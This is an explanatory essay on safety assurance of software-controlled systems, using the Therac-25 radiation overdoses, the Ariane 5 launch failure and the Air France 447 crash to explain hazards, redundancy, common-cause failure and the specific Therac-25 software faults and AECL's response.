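# Lessons from the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and Air France 447 failures for assuring complex automated systems

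## What it means to assure a software-controlled system

Assuring a system means producing justified confidence, before and during its use, that it is acceptably safe. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, writes in Communications of the ACM that engineers rarely let software control dangerous equipment directly until about 1980, and that it now controls most such equipment. The Therac-25, Ariane 5 and Air France 447 accidents, which happened in the decades after that change, have become the standard cases for teaching what can go wrong.

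The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Software errors contributed, and the machine's users, not its Canadian manufacturer AECL, tracked the problems down. The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that both guidance units had shut down just beforehand, while running software inherited from Ariane 4. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's aviation safety investigator, found that ice crystals had probably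 blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew never recognised the stall that followed.

### The basic vocabulary

A passenger lift illustrates most of the terms. Its specification is the written statement of what it must do and under which conditions. For example, it must go to the floor a passenger asks for, stay still while the doors are open, and carry up to eight people. Its operating envelope is the range of conditions for which its makers designed and tested it, which includes carrying eight people but may not include carrying a grand piano. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A lift car moving with its doors open is a hazard even if nobody gets hurt. An interlock is a device or check that physically or logically prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds. In the lift, a contact in the door frame cuts the power to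 the motor until the doors have closed.

The Therac-25 eventually got an interlock of this kind. In February 1987, AECL announced changes that included a circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse if the radiation reached an unsafe level (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). The circuit is valuable mainly because it works regardless of what the software is doing.

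The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level varies. The Wright brothers accepted far more danger than a modern airline passenger does. On the 2022 figures for commercial jets, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

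Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the usual target for computers that control physical equipment below one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion consecutive trials without a failure. At one trial a second that takes 95 years, and the trials would also have to resemble real use.

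So engineers also argue from their understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or contains each one. They set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the lift, one claim would be that the car cannot move with its doors open. The argument would rest on the door contact, and the evidence would include the wiring diagram and the results of tests with a deliberately broken contact. The setting matters because the argument holds only while the system runs in conditions like those its designers considered. It can fail without warning if the design depends on a hidden assumption, a condition that nobody recorded where later engineers, testers or users would see it.

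### Verification and validation

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that the specification is right. Suppose a lift's specification requires it to answer calls in the order they come in. If a floor catches fire and the next call comes from there, a lift that meets this specification will carry its passengers to the fire and open the doors. Verification would not catch this problem, because the lift does what its specification requires.

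Engineers often draw the traditional development process as a letter V. The left arm runs down from the requirements through the design to the individual parts. The right arm runs up through tests of the parts, then larger assemblies, then the whole system in an environment close to its real surroundings. The National Academies committee points out that a mistake costs far less to fix during requirements analysis than late in the process.

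Even plain verification is rarely exhaustive. Leveson cites an estimate of 10^40 possible states for TCAS, the system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

But Leveson thinks validation is the larger problem. She writes in Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that in hundreds of cases she has never met one in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This strong claim depends partly on how errors are classified. If "complete" is defined strictly enough, almost any coding error can count as a missing requirement. Her earlier work with Clark Turner classified errors a little differently. It called the Therac-25 accidents fairly unusual because coding errors did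 play a part, whereas most computer-related accidents come from gaps in the requirements.

Ariane 5 fits the more common pattern. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the supplier of the guidance units followed the specification it received, but that the specification left out the new rocket's trajectory. The supplier could therefore verify the unit against the specification without knowing how it would behave in an Ariane 5 flight.

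### Reliability, safety and spare units

A system is reliable if it does its specified job without failing, and safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A system can have either property without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

A system can be reliable without being safe, as Leveson illustrates with a gun. The gun is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from himself. In a crowded shopping mall, it is just as reliable but no longer safe. The opposite case is a train with a brake that clamps on whenever a wire works loose. The train will often be late, but it is usually in little danger while stopped, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a halted train as their example of a safe failure.

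Shutting down when in doubt is a good rule only for equipment that has a safe state to fall back on. A train can stop, but a rocket half a minute after lift-off can't, and neither can an airliner over the middle of the Atlantic. Ariane 5's guidance units followed this rule, and the board judged that the shutdown, more than the error that triggered it, proved fatal.

The classic way to make a system more reliable is redundancy, which means duplicating units so that one can take over when another fails. It works very well against random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn bearing. If each of two units fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000).

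Now give both units the same software, and let that software contain a design fault that some flight condition triggers once in ten thousand flights. Both units meet the condition at the same moment and both fail. The chance of losing the pair is now roughly

p² + q

where p is the chance of a random failure in one unit and q is the chance that the shared fault comes into play. With these numbers the pair fails about 101 times in a million flights, a hundred times as often as the first calculation suggested. A third identical unit would shrink the random part to one in a billion and leave q exactly where it was.

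A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant units fail for the same reason. Ariane 5 carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, and the same fault stopped both, the back-up a fraction of a second before the active unit. The inquiry board traced this to the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware failures and treating software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board recommended instead assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

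Leveson makes a similar complaint about probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine estimated failure rates for the parts into a figure for the whole. Most such assessments, she says, include only random hardware failures and assume that these are independent, which amounts to calculating p² and leaving out q. She adds that in virtually every accident she has examined, analysts had assessed the system and concluded that the accident could not or would not occur. That pattern is worrying, but a sample made up only of accidents cannot show how often such assessments are right.

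According to *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), the most effective design measures remove a hazard or make it much less likely by means other than redundancy, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, cutting needless complexity or fitting interlocks.

### Two ways to explain an accident

After an accident, investigators have to decide what counts as an explanation. The traditional explanation is a chain of events that leads back to a root cause. The Ariane board started from the break-up of the rocket and traced events back towards what it called the primary cause. The BEA attributed the Air France crash to six causes in succession, from the inconsistent airspeeds to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall.

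When an accident is described as a chain of events, investigators can check each link against recorded data, and each link marks a place where something might have interrupted the sequence. But somebody has to choose how far back to trace the causes. Leveson and Turner objected that most earlier accounts of the Therac-25 accidents stopped at a software error. They argued that fixing each flaw as it turned up did not solve the machine's safety problems, because there would always be another bug.

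Leveson's alternative starts from control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or both, sends commands to a physical process and receives information back through sensors. It chooses each command using a model of the process's current state, which is a mental model for a person and a set of stored values and rules for a computer. Most accidents happen when the model no longer matches the real state. A pilot who believes the aircraft is flying normally, for example, has no reason to begin a stall recovery. Harm can then arise even though every part met its specification, and the command may even have been right for a state the system wasn't in. Investigators therefore have to ask how the design, the training and the organisations around the machine allowed the mismatch. System safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people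 and organisations. It includes STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance.

Two comparisons are perhaps the best argument for this view. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same software error that figured in the deaths of Therac-25 patients in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The guidance software that destroyed Ariane 5 had been safe on Ariane 4. Nobody can find such dangers by studying the code alone, because they also depend on the machine that runs it.

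The system view has drawbacks too. If the boundary is drawn wide enough, almost everyone is inside it, and an explanation in which everything contributed does little to help an engineer decide what to change first. The view also fits some accidents better than others. Bloomfield and Rushby list both Ariane 5 and Air France 447 among what they call system failures, which arise from unanticipated interactions among parts that work correctly, but they allow for mixed cases in which a faulty component sets off the wider failure. Air France 447 looks like a mixed case, since its airspeed probes stopped measuring properly. In practice, good investigators use both the system view and the chain-of-events model. The Ariane board traced the chain of events step by step, then criticised the programme's culture.

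### How good the records are

The evidence on the three accidents varies greatly in quality. No authority officially investigated the Therac-25, and Leveson warns that only partial information exists on how AECL developed and managed its software. Most of what is known comes from Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, which draws on lawsuit depositions, letters, and official documents and internal memos of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many of these sources are not public and the journal printed no references to them, so readers cannot check each claim against its source, although an FDA official and a Canadian official reviewed the account before publication. *References for Therac-25 Case* (2003), an annotated bibliography, describes the article as the work of someone who took part in the cases as an expert witness. That would help explain the access to documents, but it also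 means that the main source is someone involved in the litigation. Some gaps will probably never be filled. In one lawsuit, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the lawyers could not get information about the programmer from AECL.

A proper board of inquiry investigated the Ariane 5 failure. Its nine members began work on 13 June 1996 and dated their report 19 July, about five weeks later. Their evidence was unusually good because searchers had recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, the units' memories still held the details of the failure, and simulations reproduced it. The inquiry also had limits. The heads of the European Space Agency and of CNES, the French space agency, appointed the members, and both agencies had a stake in the programme. The board did not review the whole launcher, and a more detailed technical report went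 only to a restricted readership.

The BEA took three years to investigate Air France 447, partly because search teams did not recover the flight recorders from the ocean floor until 2011. Its final report runs to nearly 300 pages, as AeroSafety World (2012) noted, and draws on the flight data and cockpit voice recording. The BEA does not apportion blame, which in France is a matter for the courts. A first criminal trial ended in 2023 with the acquittal of Airbus and Air France. On 21 May 2026, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the Paris appeal court found both companies guilty of corporate manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both have since announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, as Boursorama's *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris, Airbus et Air France* (2026) reported, so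 the conviction is not final. The two courts disagreed about causation. The trial court found negligence but no certain causal link to the crash. The appeal judges faulted it for ignoring the chain of causes to which the pilots' actions belonged, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026).

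## The Therac-25: the machine, the six overdoses and the two software faults

A medical linear accelerator treats cancer by speeding up electrons and aiming them at a tumour. If the tumour is shallow, the electrons go straight into the patient. If it is deeper, they first strike a target, which produces X-rays. The Therac-25 could do both, so a hospital needed only one machine. It produced electrons at 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV, a unit of particle energy) and X-rays at 25 MeV only. AECL had the commercial version ready in late 1982 and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

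### The turntable and the two beams

The raw beam is narrow and intense enough to injure anyone it touches, so something always has to spread or convert it before it reaches the patient. On the Therac-25 this equipment sat on a turntable, which the computer rotated to bring the right set into the beam's path. Leveson and Turner describe three positions:

- In the electron position, magnets swept the beam across the treatment area, and a detector called an ion chamber measured the dose.
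- In the X-ray position, the beam hit the target. The X-rays then passed through a flattener, a piece shaped like an upside-down ice-cream cone that made them uniform, and a second ion chamber measured them.
- In the field-light position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would fall. The beam should never have come on here, so this position had no ion chamber.

The flattener blocks most of the radiation, so to deliver an ordinary dose through it, the accelerator has to run at about 100 times the current it uses for electron treatment. This is safe as long as the target and flattener are in place. If the turntable is in any other position, the patient receives the full current directly, and if the magnets aren't sweeping the beam, nearly all of it lands on one small spot. Leveson calls this the basic hazard of machines with two modes.

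### What the Therac-20 had done in hardware

AECL had built two earlier accelerators with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 also produced electrons. Both were based on CGR machines that hospitals had already used without a computer. The partners added a PDP-11 minicomputer for convenience and kept the usual hardware interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the sweeping of the electron beam and prevented the beam from turning on if the sweeping was wrong. Mechanical interlocks gave further protection.

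AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. Since the software could monitor the hardware, the company decided not to duplicate all the old circuits and interlocks. The software now moved the turntable, checked its position by reading three small switches, set the strength of the beam and turned it on. Some hardware protection remained, including a system that cut the power when a component failed. But AECL used software checks to make sure the turntable was in the right place, where machines of this type had traditionally relied on electromechanical interlocks. A mistake in one program could therefore leave the wrong equipment in the beam's path and also let the beam come on. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors.

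### One programmer's software

One person wrote the program over several years in PDP-11 assembly language, which spells out each elementary step the processor takes. Its structure and some of its routines came from the Therac-6 program, which dated from 1972, and AECL borrowed the routines for electron mode from the Therac-20.

The machine used a purpose-built scheduler instead of a standard operating system. The scheduler started tasks every tenth of a second and ran the critical ones first, including the task that took the machine through a treatment and a "housekeeper" task that checked for faults. The task that handled the keyboard ran in whatever time was left.

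These tasks communicated through shared memory, which is risky unless the programmer controls which task can change what, and when. Suppose two cooks share a fridge. One sees enough eggs for an omelette and goes off to heat the pan, but the other uses the eggs before the first returns. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of concurrent tasks. The usual protection is to make checking and taking a single step that nothing can interrupt, as if the first cook took the eggs out while counting them. Leveson and Turner concluded from AECL's own documents that the Therac-25 had no real protection of this kind. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, adds that the program lacked self-checks that would have detected problems.

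### What the operator saw

After positioning the patient and setting some parts of the machine by hand, the operator left the shielded room, closed the door and sat down at a text terminal. She entered the beam type, energy, dose and settings such as the machine's angle. The program compared the typed settings with those she had made by hand and displayed "verified" if they matched.

The word "VERIFIED" covered less than an operator might have assumed. On the sample screen Leveson reproduces, it appears beside the angles, field size and accessories, but not beside the beam type or dose. It did not mean that the strength of the beam matched the position of the turntable, because the program apparently never compared the two.

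Operators had complained that entering a treatment took too long, so before installing the first machine, AECL changed the program to let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. They could then complete the form by pressing return several times in quick succession.

When the program detected a fault, it could stop the treatment in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. This worked up to five times before the machine forced a reset. At Hamilton, at Tyler and in the second Yakima accident, the machine responded to an overdose with a pause.

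The messages gave her little help deciding whether to continue. Many consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. According to Leveson, the company had expected to use the messages only during development. They were also very common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that after her training she believed an overdose was virtually impossible.

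On 21 March 1986, at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, the operator turned on the beam, and a moment later the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet attached to the machine listed the code as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, which suggested an underdose, so the operator pressed P to continue the treatment.

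The patient had just received a massive overdose. An ion chamber saturates when radiation exceeds the density it can measure, and on the Therac-25 a saturated chamber gave a low reading. The overdose therefore looked like an underdose, and the operator's natural response was to deliver the rest of the dose.

The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to get help when the second burst hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

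### The six overdoses

Doctors at the time measured radiation doses in rads. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads, and a dose of 500 rads over the whole body kills about half of those who receive it. Most of the overdosed Therac-25 patients received far more than 500 rads, but on a small part of the body, where the effect depends on which tissue is hit.

The figures below come from Leveson and Turner, except for the intended dose at Marietta. That figure is the usual dose according to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article for which Rose interviewed several of the hospital physicists. A dash means that neither account gives a figure.

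| Date and place | Intended dose | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | About 200 rads | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | – | 13,000 to 17,000 rads | Died of her cancer that November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | – | – (hospital staff thought it much lower than in 1987) | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired with grafts; minor disability and scarring |
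| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 180 rads | 16,500 to 25,000 rads | Paralysis of the left arm and both legs; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | – | About 25,000 rads when AECL reproduced the fault | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 86 rads | 8,000 to 10,000 rads | Died of complications that April; already had terminal cancer |

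All of these estimates are rough. When clinics later simulated the faults, the total dose varied enormously between machines, partly because the software set a different starting pulse rate on each. The dose was also difficult to measure. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault and got a reading of about 804 rads, then realised that his ion chamber had saturated. After making adjustments, he could say only that the dose was above 4,000 rads.

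### The Tyler fault: a correction within eight seconds

Most treatments at Tyler used X-rays, so the operator was in the habit of typing "x" for the beam type. Before both accidents she typed it for a patient who needed electrons, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e" and quickly moved back down the form with the return key.

Hager took the machine out of service after the second accident. The operator remembered exactly what she had done. She and Hager stayed at the console that Friday evening and, according to Rose, retyped the prescription for hours until Malfunction 54 came back. The fault depended on typing speed. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

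The program kept the beam type and energy in one shared variable, two bytes long. One task used the first of these bytes to position the turntable. The data-entry routine used the other to look up the settings for the beam. The fault then unfolded like this:

1. The operator types "x" and moves down to the bottom line of the screen. The keyboard task records that data entry is complete.
2. The data-entry routine looks up the settings for 25 MeV X-rays and begins to set a series of bending magnets. This takes about 8 seconds.
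3. A small timing routine runs once for each magnet and should also look out for corrections. It does so only while a certain flag is on, and it switches that flag off at the end of its first run. From the second magnet onwards it ignores corrections.
4. The operator goes back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom line, all before the 8 seconds are over. The keyboard task stores the new beam type, and the screen displays it.
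5. The turntable task reads the new value and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. Once the magnets are ready, the data-entry routine finds data entry complete and passes control to the next phase. It never looks up the beam settings again.
7. The operator sees "beam ready" and presses B. The accelerator runs at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron position.

This reconstruction rests on the description that AECL gave the FDA, and Leveson and Turner warn that it leaves some questions open.

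A rough calculation shows how a machine could deliver so much radiation so quickly. The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads over a field of 10 by 17 centimetres, or 170 square centimetres. If that would normally have taken about a minute, the rate was 3 rads per second. The X-ray setting multiplied the current by about 100. The beam, which the magnets weren't sweeping, fell on about 1 square centimetre instead of 170. The machine did cut the beam off, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. That gives

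3 × 100 × 170 × 0.3 ≈ 15,000 rads

which is just below the range of 16,500 to 25,000 that later simulations produced. Such close agreement must be partly luck, given how much the pulse rates varied. But it does show that a single burst, over before anyone could react, was enough.

To repair the fault, AECL changed the program to switch the flag off only after the last magnet was set, so that the timing routine would detect corrections made while any of the magnets was being set. The programmers also added a variable to show whether the cursor had left the bottom line, because the old variable recorded only that the cursor had been there at some point.

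Skilled operators were more likely to trigger this fault than beginners, who would usually take longer than 8 seconds. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even genuine tests might well have missed the fault. In a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote, Ed Miller of the FDA argued that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment, and concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results when such errors occur.

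### The Yakima fault: 255 plus 1 makes 0

The patient at Yakima on 17 January 1987 was due to receive two exposures of 4 and 3 rads, to check his position on film, and then 79 rads of X-rays. After the film exposures, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. Accounts differ on whether the operator then pressed a "set" button on the hand control or typed "set" at the console, but either command should have moved the turntable back for treatment.

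The console displayed "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam. No dose appeared on the screen. After 5 or 6 seconds the machine paused, and he pressed P. It paused again, this time displaying "flatness" as the reason. He heard the patient say something over the intercom but couldn't make it out. When he went in, the patient reported a burning feeling in his chest.

Before each treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready. Each pass added 1 to a shared variable called Class3, which the housekeeper task used as a yes-or-no signal. If Class3 was not zero, the task checked the turntable and blocked the treatment if the turntable was in the wrong position. If Class3 was zero, the task skipped the check.

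Class3 occupied one byte, which is eight binary digits and can hold values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 gives 256, which needs a ninth digit:

11111111 + 1 = 1 00000000

The byte has no room for the leading 1, so only the zeros remain. If the counter starts at zero, it returns to zero on passes 256, 512, 768 and so on, and each time the housekeeper skips the check.

The operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 returned to zero, so the program let the treatment begin with the turntable still in the field-light position. The full 25 MeV beam came on without a target or the sweeping magnets, and the mirror scattered it over the patient's chest. Because this position had no ion chamber, the console could not show a dose. AECL's measurements suggested that each of the two attempts delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, for a total of 8,000 to 10,000 rads, roughly 100 times the intended 86.

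The fault must have needed other conditions besides a "set" command arriving while the counter was at zero. If each pass took one scheduler cycle of a tenth of a second, the counter returned to zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. A command at a random moment would then have had a 1 in 256 chance, about 0.4 per cent, of arriving while it was at zero. Rose writes that the Marietta machine alone had performed 20,000 irradiations before its accident, and at that rate about 78 of them would have gone wrong, so the risk per treatment must have been far lower. The most obvious other condition is that the turntable was still in the field-light position when the program was otherwise ready to go.

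AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed non-zero number in Class3 on every pass instead of adding 1.

### The three unexplained accidents

Nobody has established which fault caused the overdoses at Marietta, at Hamilton and in the first Yakima accident. Leveson and Turner say that this can no longer be determined and that undiscovered race conditions may have been the cause. Rose, however, states as fact that the counter error caused the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents.

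She may be right about Hamilton. The operator there made five attempts, and each time the display showed "no dose", as it would with the beam in the field-light position. Miller also thought the counter error had probably caused the accident. The doses fit fairly well too. Spread over five attempts, 13,000 to 17,000 rads comes to about 2,600 to 3,400 each, closer to the 4,000 to 5,000 that AECL measured for the Yakima fault than to the much larger bursts at Tyler. And the counter would have had to be at zero only once, because pressing P resumed the treatment with the same settings. But doses varied so much between machines that this is suggestive at best.

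The case for the first Yakima accident is weaker. Both Yakima patients had striped burns, and the second patient's matched the slots in a tray in the beam's path. The similar stripes suggest that the first patient's radiation came through a similar tray, but they are little evidence of which error let the beam come on.

At Marietta, as at Tyler, the patient was due to receive electrons, and the hospital's physicist immediately suspected that the machine had failed to spread the beam. Rose reports that the physicist altered the prescription at the console in various ways, but the machine shut off the beam every time. If he typed carefully, a fault that needed fast typing would not have appeared. AECL's quality control manager later testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode at Marietta in early 1985 and believed it had fixed the problem. Leveson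 and Turner could not tell whether this problem was related to the Tyler fault.

### The same error in the Therac-20

When news of the Tyler accidents spread, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the same thing could happen on his Therac-20. At first he couldn't reproduce the problem. But his centre used the machine for teaching, and he had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week. Then the trouble would stop for months.

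New students make many kinds of mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. After two months, Borger found that certain sequences of corrections coincided with the blown fuses, and that the cause was the same error AECL had just found in the Therac-25. The protective circuits on his machine kept the beam off, so the error did nothing worse than blow fuses. AECL's quality assurance manager had apparently not known that the two machines shared the routines involved.

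In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) tried to express the difference between the two machines formally. They modelled the Therac-25's terminal, beam and turntable as three simple machines working together. They also described how they expected a nurse to behave: she types "x" or "e", presses enter, waits for "beam ready" and presses "b". The safety requirement was that the flattener must be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam.

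An automatic check showed that the Therac-25 model, despite its dangerous design, meets this requirement as long as the nurse follows the expected sequence. The researchers therefore asked how far she can depart from the sequence before the requirement fails. They add a set of extra actions, d, to the model of her expected behaviour, E, and check whether the machine is still safe when it runs together with the resulting model, E_d. The robustness of a design is the collection of the largest sets d for which the machine stays safe.

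The Therac-25 tolerates some departures, such as pressing enter or the up arrow repeatedly after choosing a mode. But it is strictly less robust than the older Therac-20, which tolerates all the same departures and more. Meira-Góes and colleagues built their models from published descriptions, not from AECL's code, so the models illustrate the fault but don't test the real program.

Correcting the error in the Therac-25 model made it exactly as robust as the Therac-20, but only with respect to what the nurse types and this one requirement. The circuits in the real Therac-20 worked whether or not anyone had found the error, and they had been blowing fuses in Chicago since the centre acquired the machine.

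## The Therac-25: why the overdoses went on for nineteen months

Hospital staff contacted AECL within about two months of every overdose, and usually much sooner, but the company did not find a software fault until April 1986, after the fifth accident. The sixth happened nine months later, while AECL and the FDA were still discussing repairs. AECL had looked for the fault in the hardware, partly because its safety analysis gave it no reason to suspect the software.

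### The 1983 safety analysis

AECL did this analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree. The analyst starts with an event to avoid, such as a beam of the wrong energy, and works backwards to whatever could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). An AND gate joins failures that must occur together, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

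According to Leveson and Turner, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of its analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles or electromagnetic noise. AECL was right that software does not wear out, but software can still cause harm if the program contains a mistake.

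The tree did contain a box for "computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10^-11 (one in 100 billion), and another for "computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10^-9 (one in 250 million). AECL justified neither number in its report. Since the analysis had excluded programming errors, both figures can cover only hardware faults and random disturbances. Leaving a cause out of an OR gate makes the total too small, and here the missing cause was by far the largest. Twice in three weeks in 1986, one machine at Tyler combined the beam strength of one mode with the turntable position of the other.

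The claim about extensive testing was weak too. AECL's quality assurance manager testified that staff had tested a small amount of the software on a simulator and otherwise tested the machine as a whole. His "2,700 hours" of testing were hours of use. When the FDA asked for a test plan in 1986, AECL replied that no single plan or report existed. An FDA reviewer also noted an apparent lack of written software specifications. Without a specification, testers have little more than a general sense of how the machine should behave to check the program against.

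### What AECL told the hospitals

Soon after the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, phoned AECL to ask whether the Therac-25 could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient had sued by November 1985, but AECL still did not investigate. Its quality assurance manager later told the FDA that the company had first heard of the injury in March 1986, apart from "some rather odd questions" from Still. Leveson and Turner think the lawsuit must have alerted some administrators earlier.

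The hospital had no paper record of the treatment because the machine's data printout was off that day. The director of radiation oncology explained that the staff had never seen an overdose of that size. The patient's doctors kept sending her back for treatment on the same machine.

After the Hamilton accident in July 1985, AECL sent an engineer but could not reproduce the problem. It suspected one of the three small switches that indicate the turntable's position. Engineers wired in the errors they thought must have occurred and found some real weaknesses, including that a single bad switch could produce an ambiguous signal. AECL changed the signals so that one failed switch no longer mattered, and added a software check on the turntable's movement. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

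Leveson guesses that AECL got this figure by combining the typical failure probability of such a switch, about 10^-5, with the chance that the other interlocks would fail. Multiplying a probability by 10^-5 makes it 100,000 times smaller, which matches the claim. But the figure is meaningful only if faulty switches were causing the overdoses. AECL had no proof of that, and in its final report on the accident it told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause.

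The number also helped mislead hospital staff. When staff at Yakima wrote to AECL in January 1986 about the striped burn on their patient's hip, AECL answered that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused it. AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff looked for another explanation and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of AECL's recent modifications and the huge improvement it claimed for them.

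After the first accident at Tyler, two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and found nothing. One of them reportedly said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, says AECL staff also told him they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second Tyler patient received his fatal dose four days later.

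By then AECL had known about Hamilton since the previous summer, had the letter from Yakima and was facing the Marietta lawsuit. It is hard to tell whether its staff were hiding this from Hager or didn't know it themselves. FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, so it is plausible that the staff didn't know. But Hager says the quality assurance manager was among those who denied knowing of other cases, and that manager would surely have known about Hamilton.

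There was also a technical reason for blaming the hardware. If the turntable ends up in the wrong place, a switch may have sent a false reading, the program may have given a wrong command, or the motor may have briefly malfunctioned. Without a log of the program's inputs and outputs, nobody can tell afterwards which of these happened. An engineer who expects a hardware fault can therefore always attribute a software error to a hardware fault that has since disappeared.

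AECL could no longer respond this way once Hager and the operator could make Malfunction 54 appear on demand. The same operator had treated both patients, which helped them reproduce it. Within two days of the second accident, AECL had reproduced the fault on its own machine.

### The regulators and the repairs

The Therac-25 went on sale without FDA approval. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market. The FDA also could not order a recall without going to court, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989). For products that emit radiation, however, it could declare a machine defective and require a corrective action plan, subject to FDA approval.

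AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986, but the agency had already heard about them from the Texas health department. The same day, AECL wrote to its customers, telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape the switch underneath in place so that operators could not use it to edit a prescription. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and told AECL to write to its customers again, because the letter had described neither the defect nor the danger.

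AECL submitted its first corrective action plan on 13 June. It proposed correcting the Tyler fault and adding a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. The FDA agreed with the general direction but wanted a test plan and details of the software changes. AECL's reply in September claimed an improvement in safety of "many orders of magnitude" but included no test plan. AECL sent a first revision in November. In December the FDA asked for more, including understandable messages in place of the malfunction codes and rigorous tests after every change to the software. AECL sent a second revision on 22 December.

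The hospitals were still using their machines, and on 17 January 1987 the second Yakima patient received his overdose. Disabling the up-arrow key had not helped, because this fault did not involve editing. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but AECL had not yet installed them.

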